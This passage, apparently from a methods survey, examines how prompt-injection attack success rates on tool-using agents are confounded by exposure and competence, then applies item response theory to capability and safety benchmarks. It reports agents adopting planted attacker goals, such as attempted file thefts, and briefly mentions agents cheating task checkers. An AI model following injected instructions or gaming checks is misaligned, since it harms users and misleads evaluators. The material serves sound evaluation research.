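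*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, which moved the planted text to progressively later tool results, has enough detail for the full calculation. It classifies a failed attack as "non-encounter" if the agent stopped before the tool call that would have returned the planted text, and as resistance otherwise. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs at each position.

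| Position of planted text | Never reached | Reached, attack failed | Attack succeeded | ASR | ASR given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st tool result | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60% | 12/18 (67%) |
| 2nd | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 4/7 (57%) |
| 3rd | 13 | 5 | 2 | 10% | 2/7 (29%) |
| 4th | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0/4 |
| 5th | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0/1 |

The plain ASR falls by two-thirds between the first position and the second, but the conditioned ASR hardly changes, so lack of exposure explains most of the drop. Later positions have too few exposed runs to tell whether the model also became more resistant.

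Neither condition fully isolates susceptibility. An agent that completes a clean task may take a different route when attacked and never reach the planted text. An exposed agent may adopt the attacker's goal but fail to achieve it, and both formulas count this as a failed attack.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) uses a third condition, reporting how often attacks succeed among runs where the agent also completed the user's task during the attack. This helps estimate how many attacks would go unnoticed, since the user receives the finished work. But it is a poor measure of susceptibility because it leaves out runs where the attack pulled the agent away from the user's task. In the WeClawArena results described earlier, the attacker succeeded in 31% of all runs but in only 15% of those where the user's task was also done. Clean success does not have this problem because no attack is present to influence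 it.

### Designs that remove the competence barrier

Researchers can also prevent unexposed runs instead of discarding them. In early trials of RedTeamCUA, their benchmark for desktop-operating agents, Liao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often failed to find the web page with the planted text. They therefore wrote scripts that carry out the opening steps and start the agent on that page, a method they call decoupled evaluation. They also confirmed beforehand that every agent could do the user's tasks without an attack present, and they left out an open model that struggled to open files and find pages.

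Decoupled evaluation does not help an agent complete the attacker's goal, so Liao and colleagues still needed their separate count of attempts, which came from a judge model that can itself make mistakes. The ranking of agents can depend on which score a reader uses:

| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
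| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general version | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Operator, with its safety checks | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the general version, but it was more susceptible because it attempted the attacker's task more often. Its ASR was lower only because it failed more often at the tasks it attempted. These percentages are high partly because each case was run three times and counted as a success if any run succeeded.

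On the 50 cases that Liao and colleagues also ran from the beginning of the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR was 100% when it started at the planted text and 50% when it had to get there itself. For OpenAI's Operator with its safety checks disabled, the rates were 94% and 42%. The researchers attribute the difference largely to capability failures, such as not finding the page.

Their breakdown of the runs supports this explanation for Claude, which ignored the planted text in only 3 of its 25 failed attacks. It only partly supports it for Operator, which failed to reach the page 11 times and failed to finish twice, but ignored the planted text 16 times. At least half of Operator's drop must therefore come from attacks that it read and ignored, although nearly all of these attacks had worked when it started on the page. Perhaps an agent that has found its own way to a page has a clearer sense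 of what the user wanted. Selection also plays a part, because the researchers had picked these 50 cases for their high ASR in the decoupled test, and cases picked for extreme results usually give less extreme ones when tested again. In either case, incompetence alone does not account for the difference between the decoupled and end-to-end scores.

WASP, the benchmark for web-browsing agents, uses the same two devices. It also keeps the user's tasks very simple, so that few agents fail them for lack of skill.

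Very simple tasks, however, may not expose the agent to the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one WASP task, posting a fixed comment on a software issue, does not require the agent to read the issue's description, which contains the attack. The paper's version makes the correct comment depend on the description, so the agent has to read it. The same revision also made the attacks less conspicuous, so a higher ASR on the new version would not show how much the forced reading contributed.

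Where neither repair is possible, researchers can at least say which agents they did not really test. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted fake papers in a network of academic citations to see if agents would get trapped following them. Llama 3 70B entered the trap far less often than the other four agents. But it used the tools enough to count as engaged in only 8 of its runs (1.8%), and it was trapped in 7 of those. The paper calls this "incapacity, not immunity" and treats such agents as untested. Eight runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they do show that the low score was not evidence of resistance.

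### Conditioning changes which tasks count

A conditioned score covers only the tasks an agent completes or reaches, so each agent is scored on a different set. If attacks work better on some tasks than on others, this creates a selection problem when comparing strong and weak agents, even though conditioning appears to put them on an equal footing.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, with one attack on each. Two equally susceptible agents each fall for 10% of the attacks they encounter on easy tasks and 40% of those they encounter on hard tasks. When they fall for an attack, they always succeed in carrying out the attacker's goal. Hard tasks might be riskier because they involve many unfamiliar steps, so one more strange instruction does not stand out.

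The strong agent completes all 100 tasks in clean runs, so its ASR given clean success is (5 + 20)/100 = 25%. The weak agent completes only the 50 easy tasks, so its ASR given clean success is 5/50 = 10%. The weak agent looks much more resistant, although the two agents would respond identically to every attack.

| Score | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ASR, if both agents read every planted text | 25% | 25% |
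| Plain ASR, if the weak agent never reaches the text in hard tasks | 25% | 5% |
| ASR given clean success | 25% | 10% |
| ASR on the tasks that both complete clean | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, the plain ASR was already correct, and conditioning would introduce the error. In the second, conditioning helps but removes only part of the gap. A researcher who doesn't know which row applies cannot tell whether the conditioned score is an improvement. If attacks on easy tasks are more effective, the bias can also go the other way and make the weak agent look worse. The bias disappears only if attack success is unrelated to whatever determines which tasks count.

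Conditioning on exposure has the same problem, and Chen and colleagues' Android benchmark shows how large it can be. Their published ASR counts only the tasks in which the agent reached the planted text, which number between 89 and 130 of the 142 depending on the agent. How the agent would have responded to the attacks it did not reach is unknown, but its rate over all 142 tasks would be lowest if it had resisted all of them and highest if it had adopted all of them.

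| Agent | Tasks where it reached the text | Published ASR | Possible range over all 142 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 61–70% |
| Qwen3.5 | 124 | 51.6% | 45–58% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 41–58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 40–56% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 106 | 44.3% | 33–58% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 25–63% |

Leaving aside chance variation between runs, Gemini-3-Pro comes out as more susceptible than Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GUI-Owl-1.5, whatever the results of the missing tasks would have been. It may not be more susceptible than MAI-UI-8B, which has the best published score, because MAI-UI-8B missed so many attacks that its susceptibility rate could have almost any value. The extreme assumptions behind these ranges are unlikely to be true, but we can't tell from the published scores alone how far they are from the truth.

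These limits are much more useful when few runs are missing. Karamchandani and colleagues gave the harmful tools in Agent Security Bench neutral names to test the effect on attack success. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 4.1% of runs with the original names and 5.9% with the new ones. Dropping those runs could have biased the comparison, so the researchers calculated the effect in three ways. The new names raised the ASR by 13.2 percentage points when the failed runs were excluded, 12.0 when they were all counted as resisted attacks, and 13.9 when they were all counted as successful ones, so the failed runs could not have produced the result.

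### Comparing agents on shared tasks

The selection problem can be fixed directly by comparing agents only on tasks that all of them complete when not under attack. In the example, these are the 50 easy tasks, and both agents correctly score 10%. The comparison is fair because both agents face the same attacks on the same tasks, as long as both also read the planted text during the attacked runs.

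Scoring only the shared tasks discards the other half of the benchmark. That half included good evidence that the strong agent falls for 40% of the attacks on hard tasks. The shared score of 10% ranks the two agents correctly but badly understates the danger of using the strong one for difficult work, which is the work people are most likely to give it.

The shared set also shrinks as more agents are compared. Gemini-3-Pro and MAI-UI-8B must share at least 77 exposed tasks. The six Android agents together missed 165 attacks on 142 tasks, so the number of tasks that all six reached could be anywhere from 0 to 89, depending on how much their misses overlapped. A single very weak agent can make the whole comparison impossible. In the AgentDojo runs by Shahriyar and colleagues, at least one combination of model and instructions completed none of the 12 clean Workspace tasks, so no shared set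 exists.

Chance failures can also exclude tasks that the agents usually complete. If six agents each complete a task 90% of the time, the chance that all six complete it in one clean run each is 53%. Repeating the clean runs excludes fewer tasks this way but costs more. Benchmarks have few cases to spare. Shaw calculates that a researcher needs 62 attacks for each defence compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 60% to 35%, and that benchmark had 43 before any filtering.

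A method that discards fewer runs is to sort tasks into bands of difficulty, calculate each agent's ASR in every band and average the results with the same weights for every agent. The strong agent would correctly score 25%. But the weak agent has no score for the hard band under the clean-success rule, so its average is undefined unless a researcher assumes how results on easy tasks carry over to hard ones. Evidence for this assumption would come from agents that have results on both, and from tasks that only some of the agents share. A joint model makes the assumption explicit and estimates the traits of the agents and the properties of the test cases together, using the runs that a shared-task comparison discards.

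## Item response theory and its use on capability benchmarks

Item response theory (IRT) is the best-known family of models that jointly estimate characteristics of test-takers and test questions. Psychologists developed it to score exams. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory*, a review for statisticians, that international school assessments such as PISA use it, with each pupil answering only some of the questions. On an AI benchmark, agents replace pupils and tasks replace questions. Researchers have also applied IRT to safety benchmarks, but it is easier to explain on ordinary tasks, where it measures competence.

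### From a table of results to the Rasch model

IRT starts from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each item. In this invented example, 1 means the agent completed the task, 0 means it failed, and a dash means it never tried.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Agent B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

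Agents A and B have the same pass rate, two out of three. But B completed task 3, which A failed, and task 4, which C failed, so B is probably the better agent. The pass rate doesn't reflect this evidence because it weights all tasks equally.

The simplest IRT model, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, gives each agent one number, its ability θ, and each item one number, its difficulty *b*. The probability that the agent succeeds on the item is

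P = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 50% at zero, so an agent has an even chance of succeeding on an item whose difficulty matches its ability. An agent with θ = 1 succeeds 73% of the time on an item with *b* = 0 and 27% of the time on an item with *b* = 2.

The unit of this scale is the logit. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success, P / (1 − P), by e, or about 2.7. This factor is the same for every item because the odds equal e^(θ − *b*), so the difficulty cancels when one agent's odds are divided by another's. The gap in pass rates, however, depends on the item. Agents with abilities of 2 and 1 succeed 88% and 73% of the time on an item with *b* = 0, but only 5% and 2% of the time on an item with *b* = 5, so their pass rates would be almost equal on a very hard benchmark.

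### Items that separate agents well or badly

The Rasch model assumes that all items are equally good at telling strong agents from weak ones. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination *a*:

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

The table shows three items with the same difficulty, *b* = 0.

| Discrimination | Agent with θ = −1 | Agent with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2 | 12% | 88% |
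| *a* = 1 (as in the Rasch model) | 27% | 73% |
| *a* = 0.5 | 38% | 62% |

Success on the top item is good evidence of ability, while success on the bottom item depends more on luck or on something the test does not measure. The top item is also the hardest of the three for the weak agent and the easiest for the strong one. So in the 2PL model, *b* is only the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, and the order of item difficulty can differ between agents.

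Discrimination can be negative, meaning that stronger agents fail the item more often than weaker ones. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) argues that this should not happen in a well-chosen set of problems, so a negative value is a reason to inspect the item. Exam researchers often add a third item parameter, the chance of guessing the answer, but it matters less for agents, which seldom repair a program by guessing.

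### Estimating agents and items together

The abilities and difficulties are unknown, so they are estimated by searching for the values that make the observed table most probable. Under the model, the probability of the whole table for any proposed set of values is the product of P for every 1 and 1 − P for every 0, ignoring the dashes. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a method that alternates between item parameters and abilities. It starts from rough ability estimates, such as the number of tasks each agent completed, and finds the item parameters that fit them best. It then holds those item parameters fixed, improves the ability estimates, and repeats.

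Extreme results can make the best-fitting estimates infinite. No agent completed task 5 in the example, so raising the estimate of its difficulty always makes the results in the table slightly more probable. A common remedy is to assume beforehand that abilities and difficulties follow bell curves. This prior keeps the estimates finite by moving them towards the middle, and it has the most influence where there are the fewest results.

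Exam researchers usually estimate item parameters by averaging over a distribution of possible abilities. Estimating each person's ability at the same time as the item parameters can leave an error in those parameters if the test is short, no matter how many people take it. AI benchmarks, by contrast, tend to have few agents and many tasks, and the number of agents limits how reliable the item parameters are.

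Only differences on the scale have meaning. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − *b*, and therefore every probability, unchanged. In the 2PL model, doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Studies therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to zero. An ability of 0 then means average among the agents tested, not a complete lack of ability, and an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1. An ability of 1.5 in one study is comparable to 1.5 in another only if the studies share agents or items.

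Shared agents and items also allow IRT to compare agents that took different tests. In the example, A and B have only task 3 in common, but C took all five tasks, which puts A and B on one scale. Comparing A and B only on shared tasks would discard everything except task 3. Chen and colleagues note in their IRT review that joint estimation makes this link automatically when the sets of items overlap enough. But IRT still needs some overlap. If C were missing and B had never tried task 3, the table would split into two unconnected blocks. A researcher could then add the same number, of any size, to A's ability and to the difficulty of A's tasks without affecting the fit, so the data could not determine the gap in ability between A and B.

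### One trait and independent results

One of the two assumptions behind these comparisons is that a single trait captures everything about an agent that affects its results. If some agents are better at databases and others at web design, their estimated abilities on a mixed benchmark partly reflect how many tasks of each kind it contains.

The other assumption is local independence, which means that once an agent's ability is known, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. Two coding tasks might violate this if they use the same program and an agent fails both because it cannot install that program. The model would then count one problem as two pieces of evidence and overstate the precision of the ability estimate. AgentDojo's attacked runs would have this problem if each counted as a separate item, because many of them share a user task.

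### Early uses in machine learning

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) traces the practice of scoring language-processing models by IRT ability instead of accuracy to Lalor, Wu and Yu in 2016. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo then fitted the 2PL model to results from Atari games and a general video-game competition. They added a measure of generality, which is high when an agent does well on easy games and badly on hard ones, and low when its successes are scattered across difficulty levels. By 2024, the main attraction of IRT was lower evaluation cost. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues used it to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from about a hundred items.

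Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warned that all of these estimates depend on which systems and problems a study includes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* and avoided the problem by rating the tasks directly. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, then had a language model use them to rate 16,108 test questions. A question's ratings do not change when new models appear, but their usefulness depends on whether the rubrics describe what makes questions hard for AI systems.

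### Separating the model from its scaffold

A coding agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and chances to retry. A leaderboard score belongs to the combination. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to divide the credit by making an agent's ability the sum of two parts:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − *b*).

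This also links leaderboards. The same complete agent seldom appears on two of them, but the same model or scaffold often does.

Ge and colleagues used public results from four coding benchmarks. To test the sum, they hid the results of some agents and predicted which tasks those agents would complete. Each hidden agent's model and scaffold appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the predictions scored 0.930. Using each task's average success rate as the prediction scored 0.852, and an ordinary IRT model fitted with the hidden results included scored 0.949.

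Good predictions do not prove that model and scaffold abilities add up, however. In a separate test on hidden results, the sum of the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller scored 0.937. The three rules predicted nearly as well as each other but describe very different agents. For example, if only the smaller ability counts, a better model doesn't help when the scaffold is weaker.

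Bulut tested the sum more directly by adding a third part, specific to each pair of model and scaffold. He treated all three parts as random effects, assuming that each follows a bell curve and estimating how widely it varies. If abilities simply add up, the pair part should not vary.

| Results used | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
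| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs in which models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The table shows how much of the variation in ability comes from each part. The scaffold's 38% in the top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the results determine only the sum of their contributions, and the prior determines the split. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis using only the runs where every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. The scaffold's share fell to 14%, though with so few runs the plausible range is 2% to 39%.

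On both benchmarks, the fit was clearly worse without the term for each pairing of language model and scaffold, so their abilities do not strictly add up. One company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. But such effects are small on average. For combinations left out of the fit, the predicted pass rate was off by 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Averaging the same language model's other runs did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points.

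The pair part also contains noise. Repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold labels differed more than measurement error could explain, perhaps because the scaffold had changed between versions. Bad data can also distort the pair part's estimated variance, which was more than five times as large before Bulut removed two runs whose files contradicted their reported scores. One of those runs had a reported score of 69.6%, but its files marked every task as failed.

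### A scale across 17 benchmarks

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) assembled 415,470 results from 17 agent benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, web browsing, cybersecurity and office work. The main analysis includes 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. Those tasks and agents form about 2.6 million possible pairs, at most 16% of which have a result. Krsteski and Meyer fitted a Rasch model to the available results, assuming that abilities and difficulties are normally distributed and that the average ability is zero. These assumptions matter when so many results are missing, because an error in a poorly measured agent's estimated ability can otherwise carry over into the estimated difficulty of the tasks it tried.

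They aimed to predict how hard a new task would be from its description, before paying for any agent to try it. Ge and colleagues had attempted the same kind of prediction for coding tasks, and they report that a full run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. Using information about each task's wording, tests and solution, they reached an AUC of 0.841 for new tasks on that benchmark.

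Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC is a misleading measure for this purpose. They gave every task in their collection the same difficulty and still obtained an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Ge and colleagues had a similar baseline of 0.718, so most of their improvement over chance, from 0.5 to 0.841, required no knowledge of the tasks.

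Krsteski and Meyer instead checked whether their predictions put a benchmark's tasks in the right order, using a rank correlation that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.225 when it did not. For now, finding out how hard a task is for agents requires running agents on it.

### IRT on security work

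Two recent benchmarks apply IRT to cybersecurity, but they measure an agent's competence at security work, not its susceptibility to attack. The agent receives a program with planted flaws and has to find and fix them. The material it reads contains no hidden instructions aimed at it, so an agent could rank first on both benchmarks and still follow malicious instructions in any email.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 250 such tasks, based on real open-source programs. The agents were not told what kind of flaw each program contained or where it was. A repair passes only if known attacks on the program now fail and the program still works. Each agent made four attempts at every task, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average pass rate, 67.1%.

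Because every agent attempted every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks the agents in the same order as their pass rates, but it also places agents and tasks on a common scale. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues divided the agents into three tiers, whose predicted chances of success on the task of median difficulty are 77%, 61% and 42%. In logits, the top tier is about 0.8 above the middle tier and 1.5 above the bottom one. On a task one logit harder, the model predicts chances of about 55%, 37% and 21%. The fit also places 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, which means that even this agent should fail them more than half the time. That count is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks.

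The ability estimates also depend on what counts as a failure. CWE-bench recorded a failed attempt when a provider's safety filter refused the request. This is consistent with defining competence as what an agent completes, but a low estimate may then partly reflect a strict filter rather than a lack of skill. A single estimate per agent also doesn't show that different agents lead on different kinds of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were each best in three of ten categories.

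*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) used IRT to decide which tasks to run. In the 2PL model, the information a task provides about an agent's ability is *a*²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the agent has an even chance of success. With *a* = 1, a task that the agent passes half the time provides 0.25 units of information and one that it passes 90% of the time provides 0.09, so almost three of the easier tasks are needed to match one of the harder ones. Adaptive testing therefore re-estimates ability after each result or batch of results, then selects the most informative remaining tasks.

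SecProbe has AI agents write new tasks when the existing ones are too easy, too hard or do too little to distinguish the agents being tested. Luo and colleagues produced 353 tasks this way and tested nine models, each in two scaffolds. No combination passed more than 28.3% of its runs. Starting from the same 150 tasks, the adaptive method needed 244 tasks in total to measure these agents to a set standard. Adding tasks at random took 328, and writing them all in one go took 346.

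Luo and colleagues also tested three models that had not been used to create the tasks or estimate their difficulty. Adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to come close to the ability estimates from the full set, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed order. Because the comparison was with SecProbe's own longer test, this result shows that the short test agrees with the long one, but not that either measures security skill correctly. Bulut found a smaller advantage on SWE-bench Verified, where ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated 0.98 with those from all 500 tasks, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks.

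In both studies, the choice between the Rasch and 2PL models had little effect on agent rankings. The rankings from the two models correlated at 0.96 in SecProbe. On SWE-bench Verified, the 2PL model fitted the results clearly better, but the ability estimates from the two models correlated at 0.995. Discrimination matters more for choosing tasks than for ranking agents. When Luo and colleagues switched to the Rasch model, 4 of the 20 highest-ranked tasks changed.

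### Hard tasks and broken tasks

An IRT difficulty estimate summarizes which agents failed a task. Krsteski and Meyer acknowledge that it may also reflect the strictness of the checker, the agents' familiarity with the task and whether the task is possible. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined how often apparent difficulty has such causes. From the development records of Terminal-Bench 3, which include 639 scored tasks, they selected the 125 that no agent had passed honestly. For each, they checked whether the task author's own solution worked, whether the test environment had failed and whether an agent could cheat the checker.

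| What the records showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's solution passed and no other fault appeared | 78 |
| The author's solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by cheating the checker | 4 |
| There was too little evidence to decide | 21 |

Even the 78 may not be hard, because for 53 of them the records contain only one run of the author's solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues object that IRT infers item properties from the same responses that produce the scores, without independent evidence of what went wrong. On one task, agents failed all 33 attempts although the author's solution worked. On another, the infrastructure broke down in all 18 attempts before the agents had done any substantial work. Each task appears as a column of zeros in the results table, and an IRT model would give both a very high difficulty.

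More flexible models help only partly. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a ceiling, which is the maximum probability of success however able the agent is. For example, if a task's software crashes in half of all runs, the ceiling is 50%. Evaluators can detect this ceiling if very strong agents keep failing half the time. But when no agent has ever passed a task, a ceiling of zero and an extremely high difficulty fit the results equally well.

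Krsteski and Meyer suggest comparing a task's fitted difficulty with the difficulty they predicted from its description. Their collection contained two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had discussed in an audit. The one that lacked necessary information was much harder than predicted, and the one that may have been in the models' training data was easier. Two examples are too few to show that the method works in general, but it could help researchers choose which tasks to inspect.

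The surest evidence that an unsolved task can be solved comes from outside the table of results. CWE-bench accepted a task only if a reference repair passed its checks and the unrepaired program failed them, so each of its 20 unsolved tasks has at least one known solution. A task that is broken for every agent barely affects their ranking, since they all fail it, but it does more to undermine claims about what agents cannot do. In a security benchmark, a fault can also make agents look resistant to an attack. If the software fails to deliver the attack, as in the benchmark that Shaw audited, and nothing takes its place, an IRT model will estimate that the attack is very weak, even though no agent faced it.

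## Treating resistance to attack as a single trait

The simplest way to apply IRT to attacks is to treat resisting an attack as the correct answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, gives the 2PL model in this form:

P(resists) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

The same formula applies, but θ is now the language model's robustness, *b* is the strength of the attack, and *a* is how sharply the attack separates robust models from less robust ones. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − P.

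Because the method also estimates the strength of each attack, it can correct for some models facing stronger attacks than others. Suppose that *a* = 1 for every attack, and that one model has an ASR of 27% against attacks of strength 0 while another has an ASR of 50% against attacks of strength 2. The second model is more robust (2 versus 1) even though its ASR is higher.

However, the formula has no term for competence. Any failed attack counts as resisted, and an attack with a hard goal looks weak. A one-trait model would count the file thefts that GPT-4o attempted but never completed in the RedTeamCUA tests as resisted, and would rate those attacks as very weak.

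### One trait per benchmark

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits this model separately to six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 language models on each. In four of them, the language model replies to a prompt meant to draw out harmful content, and a judge model grades the reply. The other two, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, are multiple-choice tests. The paper reduces every result to safe or unsafe, so a slightly unsafe reply counts the same as a very dangerous one.

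The robustness estimates rank the models in nearly the same order as their raw safety scores, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. This is expected when every model answers the same items, and it means the trait has the same confounds as the raw score. The fitted statistical model also reproduced the share of safe answers on each item, with a typical error of at most four percentage points. This fit is weak evidence for a single trait, because it was checked on the same data used for fitting, and almost any statistical model with a separate difficulty for each item would pass that check.

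Estimating robustness as a single trait is most useful for distinguishing models whose raw scores are close to 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% could have estimates almost five units apart.

Much of this extra resolution probably comes from the change of scale. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, those two scores mean 43 unsafe replies and 1. Converting them to log-odds puts them 3.8 apart without any IRT model. The wider spacing is reasonable, since one model gives 43 times as many unsafe replies as the other, but it depends heavily on the better model's single unsafe reply. A second would lower that model's log-odds by 0.7, while one more from the other model would lower its log-odds by only 0.02.

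Spagliardi and colleagues mainly wanted to make benchmarks less expensive to run. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 were enough to rank new models much as the full benchmark did (a correlation of 0.91). On HarmBench, random items worked about as well as adaptively chosen ones.

### Eight benchmarks and at least two traits

If robustness were a single trait, estimates of a model's robustness from different safety benchmarks should largely agree. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark. It then applied factor analysis to the estimates for the 134 language models with complete results, looking for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations among the eight benchmarks' estimates.

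One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers use three factors but are confident only that at least two are needed, because different statistical criteria give different numbers.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How each scores replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Judge models |
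| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The factor names are the researchers' own summaries, and the third is the least certain. The third factor's two benchmarks are the only ones that score replies by string matching (searching for set phrases), so this factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

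OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. How models treat harmless requests thus predicts about 45% to 59% of the variation in robustness on those two benchmarks. Averaging the three scores partly cancels them out, so a model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses almost nothing can both have a middling average.

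Estimates for individual items are much less reliable than those for models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the language models into two random halves, found the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Only 38% remained on HarmBench and 28% on AdvBench. With so few models, some items separate strict models from lenient ones by luck. Adding priors raised the figures to 76% and 68%. Even so, evaluators who think they have found an especially revealing attack should check it on models that weren't used to choose it.

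### An audit of HarmBench

Even a single benchmark may measure more than one trait. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench using published results for 81 models on 398 items. They chose it because models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three similar datasets, which left too little variation to analyse. HarmBench has 199 direct requests for harmful content, 99 requests with a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A reply passed only if both judge models gave it full marks.

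The researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the results, fitted several IRT models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better. The last column converts each log-loss into a typical value of *p*.

| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical *p* |
|---|---|---|
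| One trait, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, 2PL plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one per subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The top row overstates the case against a single trait. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL model, so the 2PL model should fit the training results at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fit them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. The fairer comparison is 0.322 against 0.258, where three traits still predicted better than one in all five repetitions.

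Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits beat one by just 0.278 to 0.293. They suggest that copyright stands apart because reproducing a text depends mostly on having memorised it. A model that has not memorised a song's lyrics can therefore pass the item without being any more inclined to refuse.

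The audit also tested for differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is harder for one group than for another at the same trait level. The researchers sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of estimated robustness and compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. They set the threshold for a suspicious difference by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no DIF. Thirteen items exceeded the threshold when they matched the models on a single robustness estimate, but only one did when they matched them separately on each of the three traits.

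Differential item functioning (DIF) means that models from different groups with the same overall score have different chances of passing an item, so groups can differ in average score without it. Closed models passed 78% of the items and open models 51%, but no item showed DIF between these groups. We would expect the 13 developer differences if models matched on a single score had different mixtures of strengths. For example, one model might reach a given score by withholding copyrighted text and another by refusing direct requests. Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate trait estimates could also have absorbed real differences between the developers, because those estimates come from the same items that the DIF test examines.

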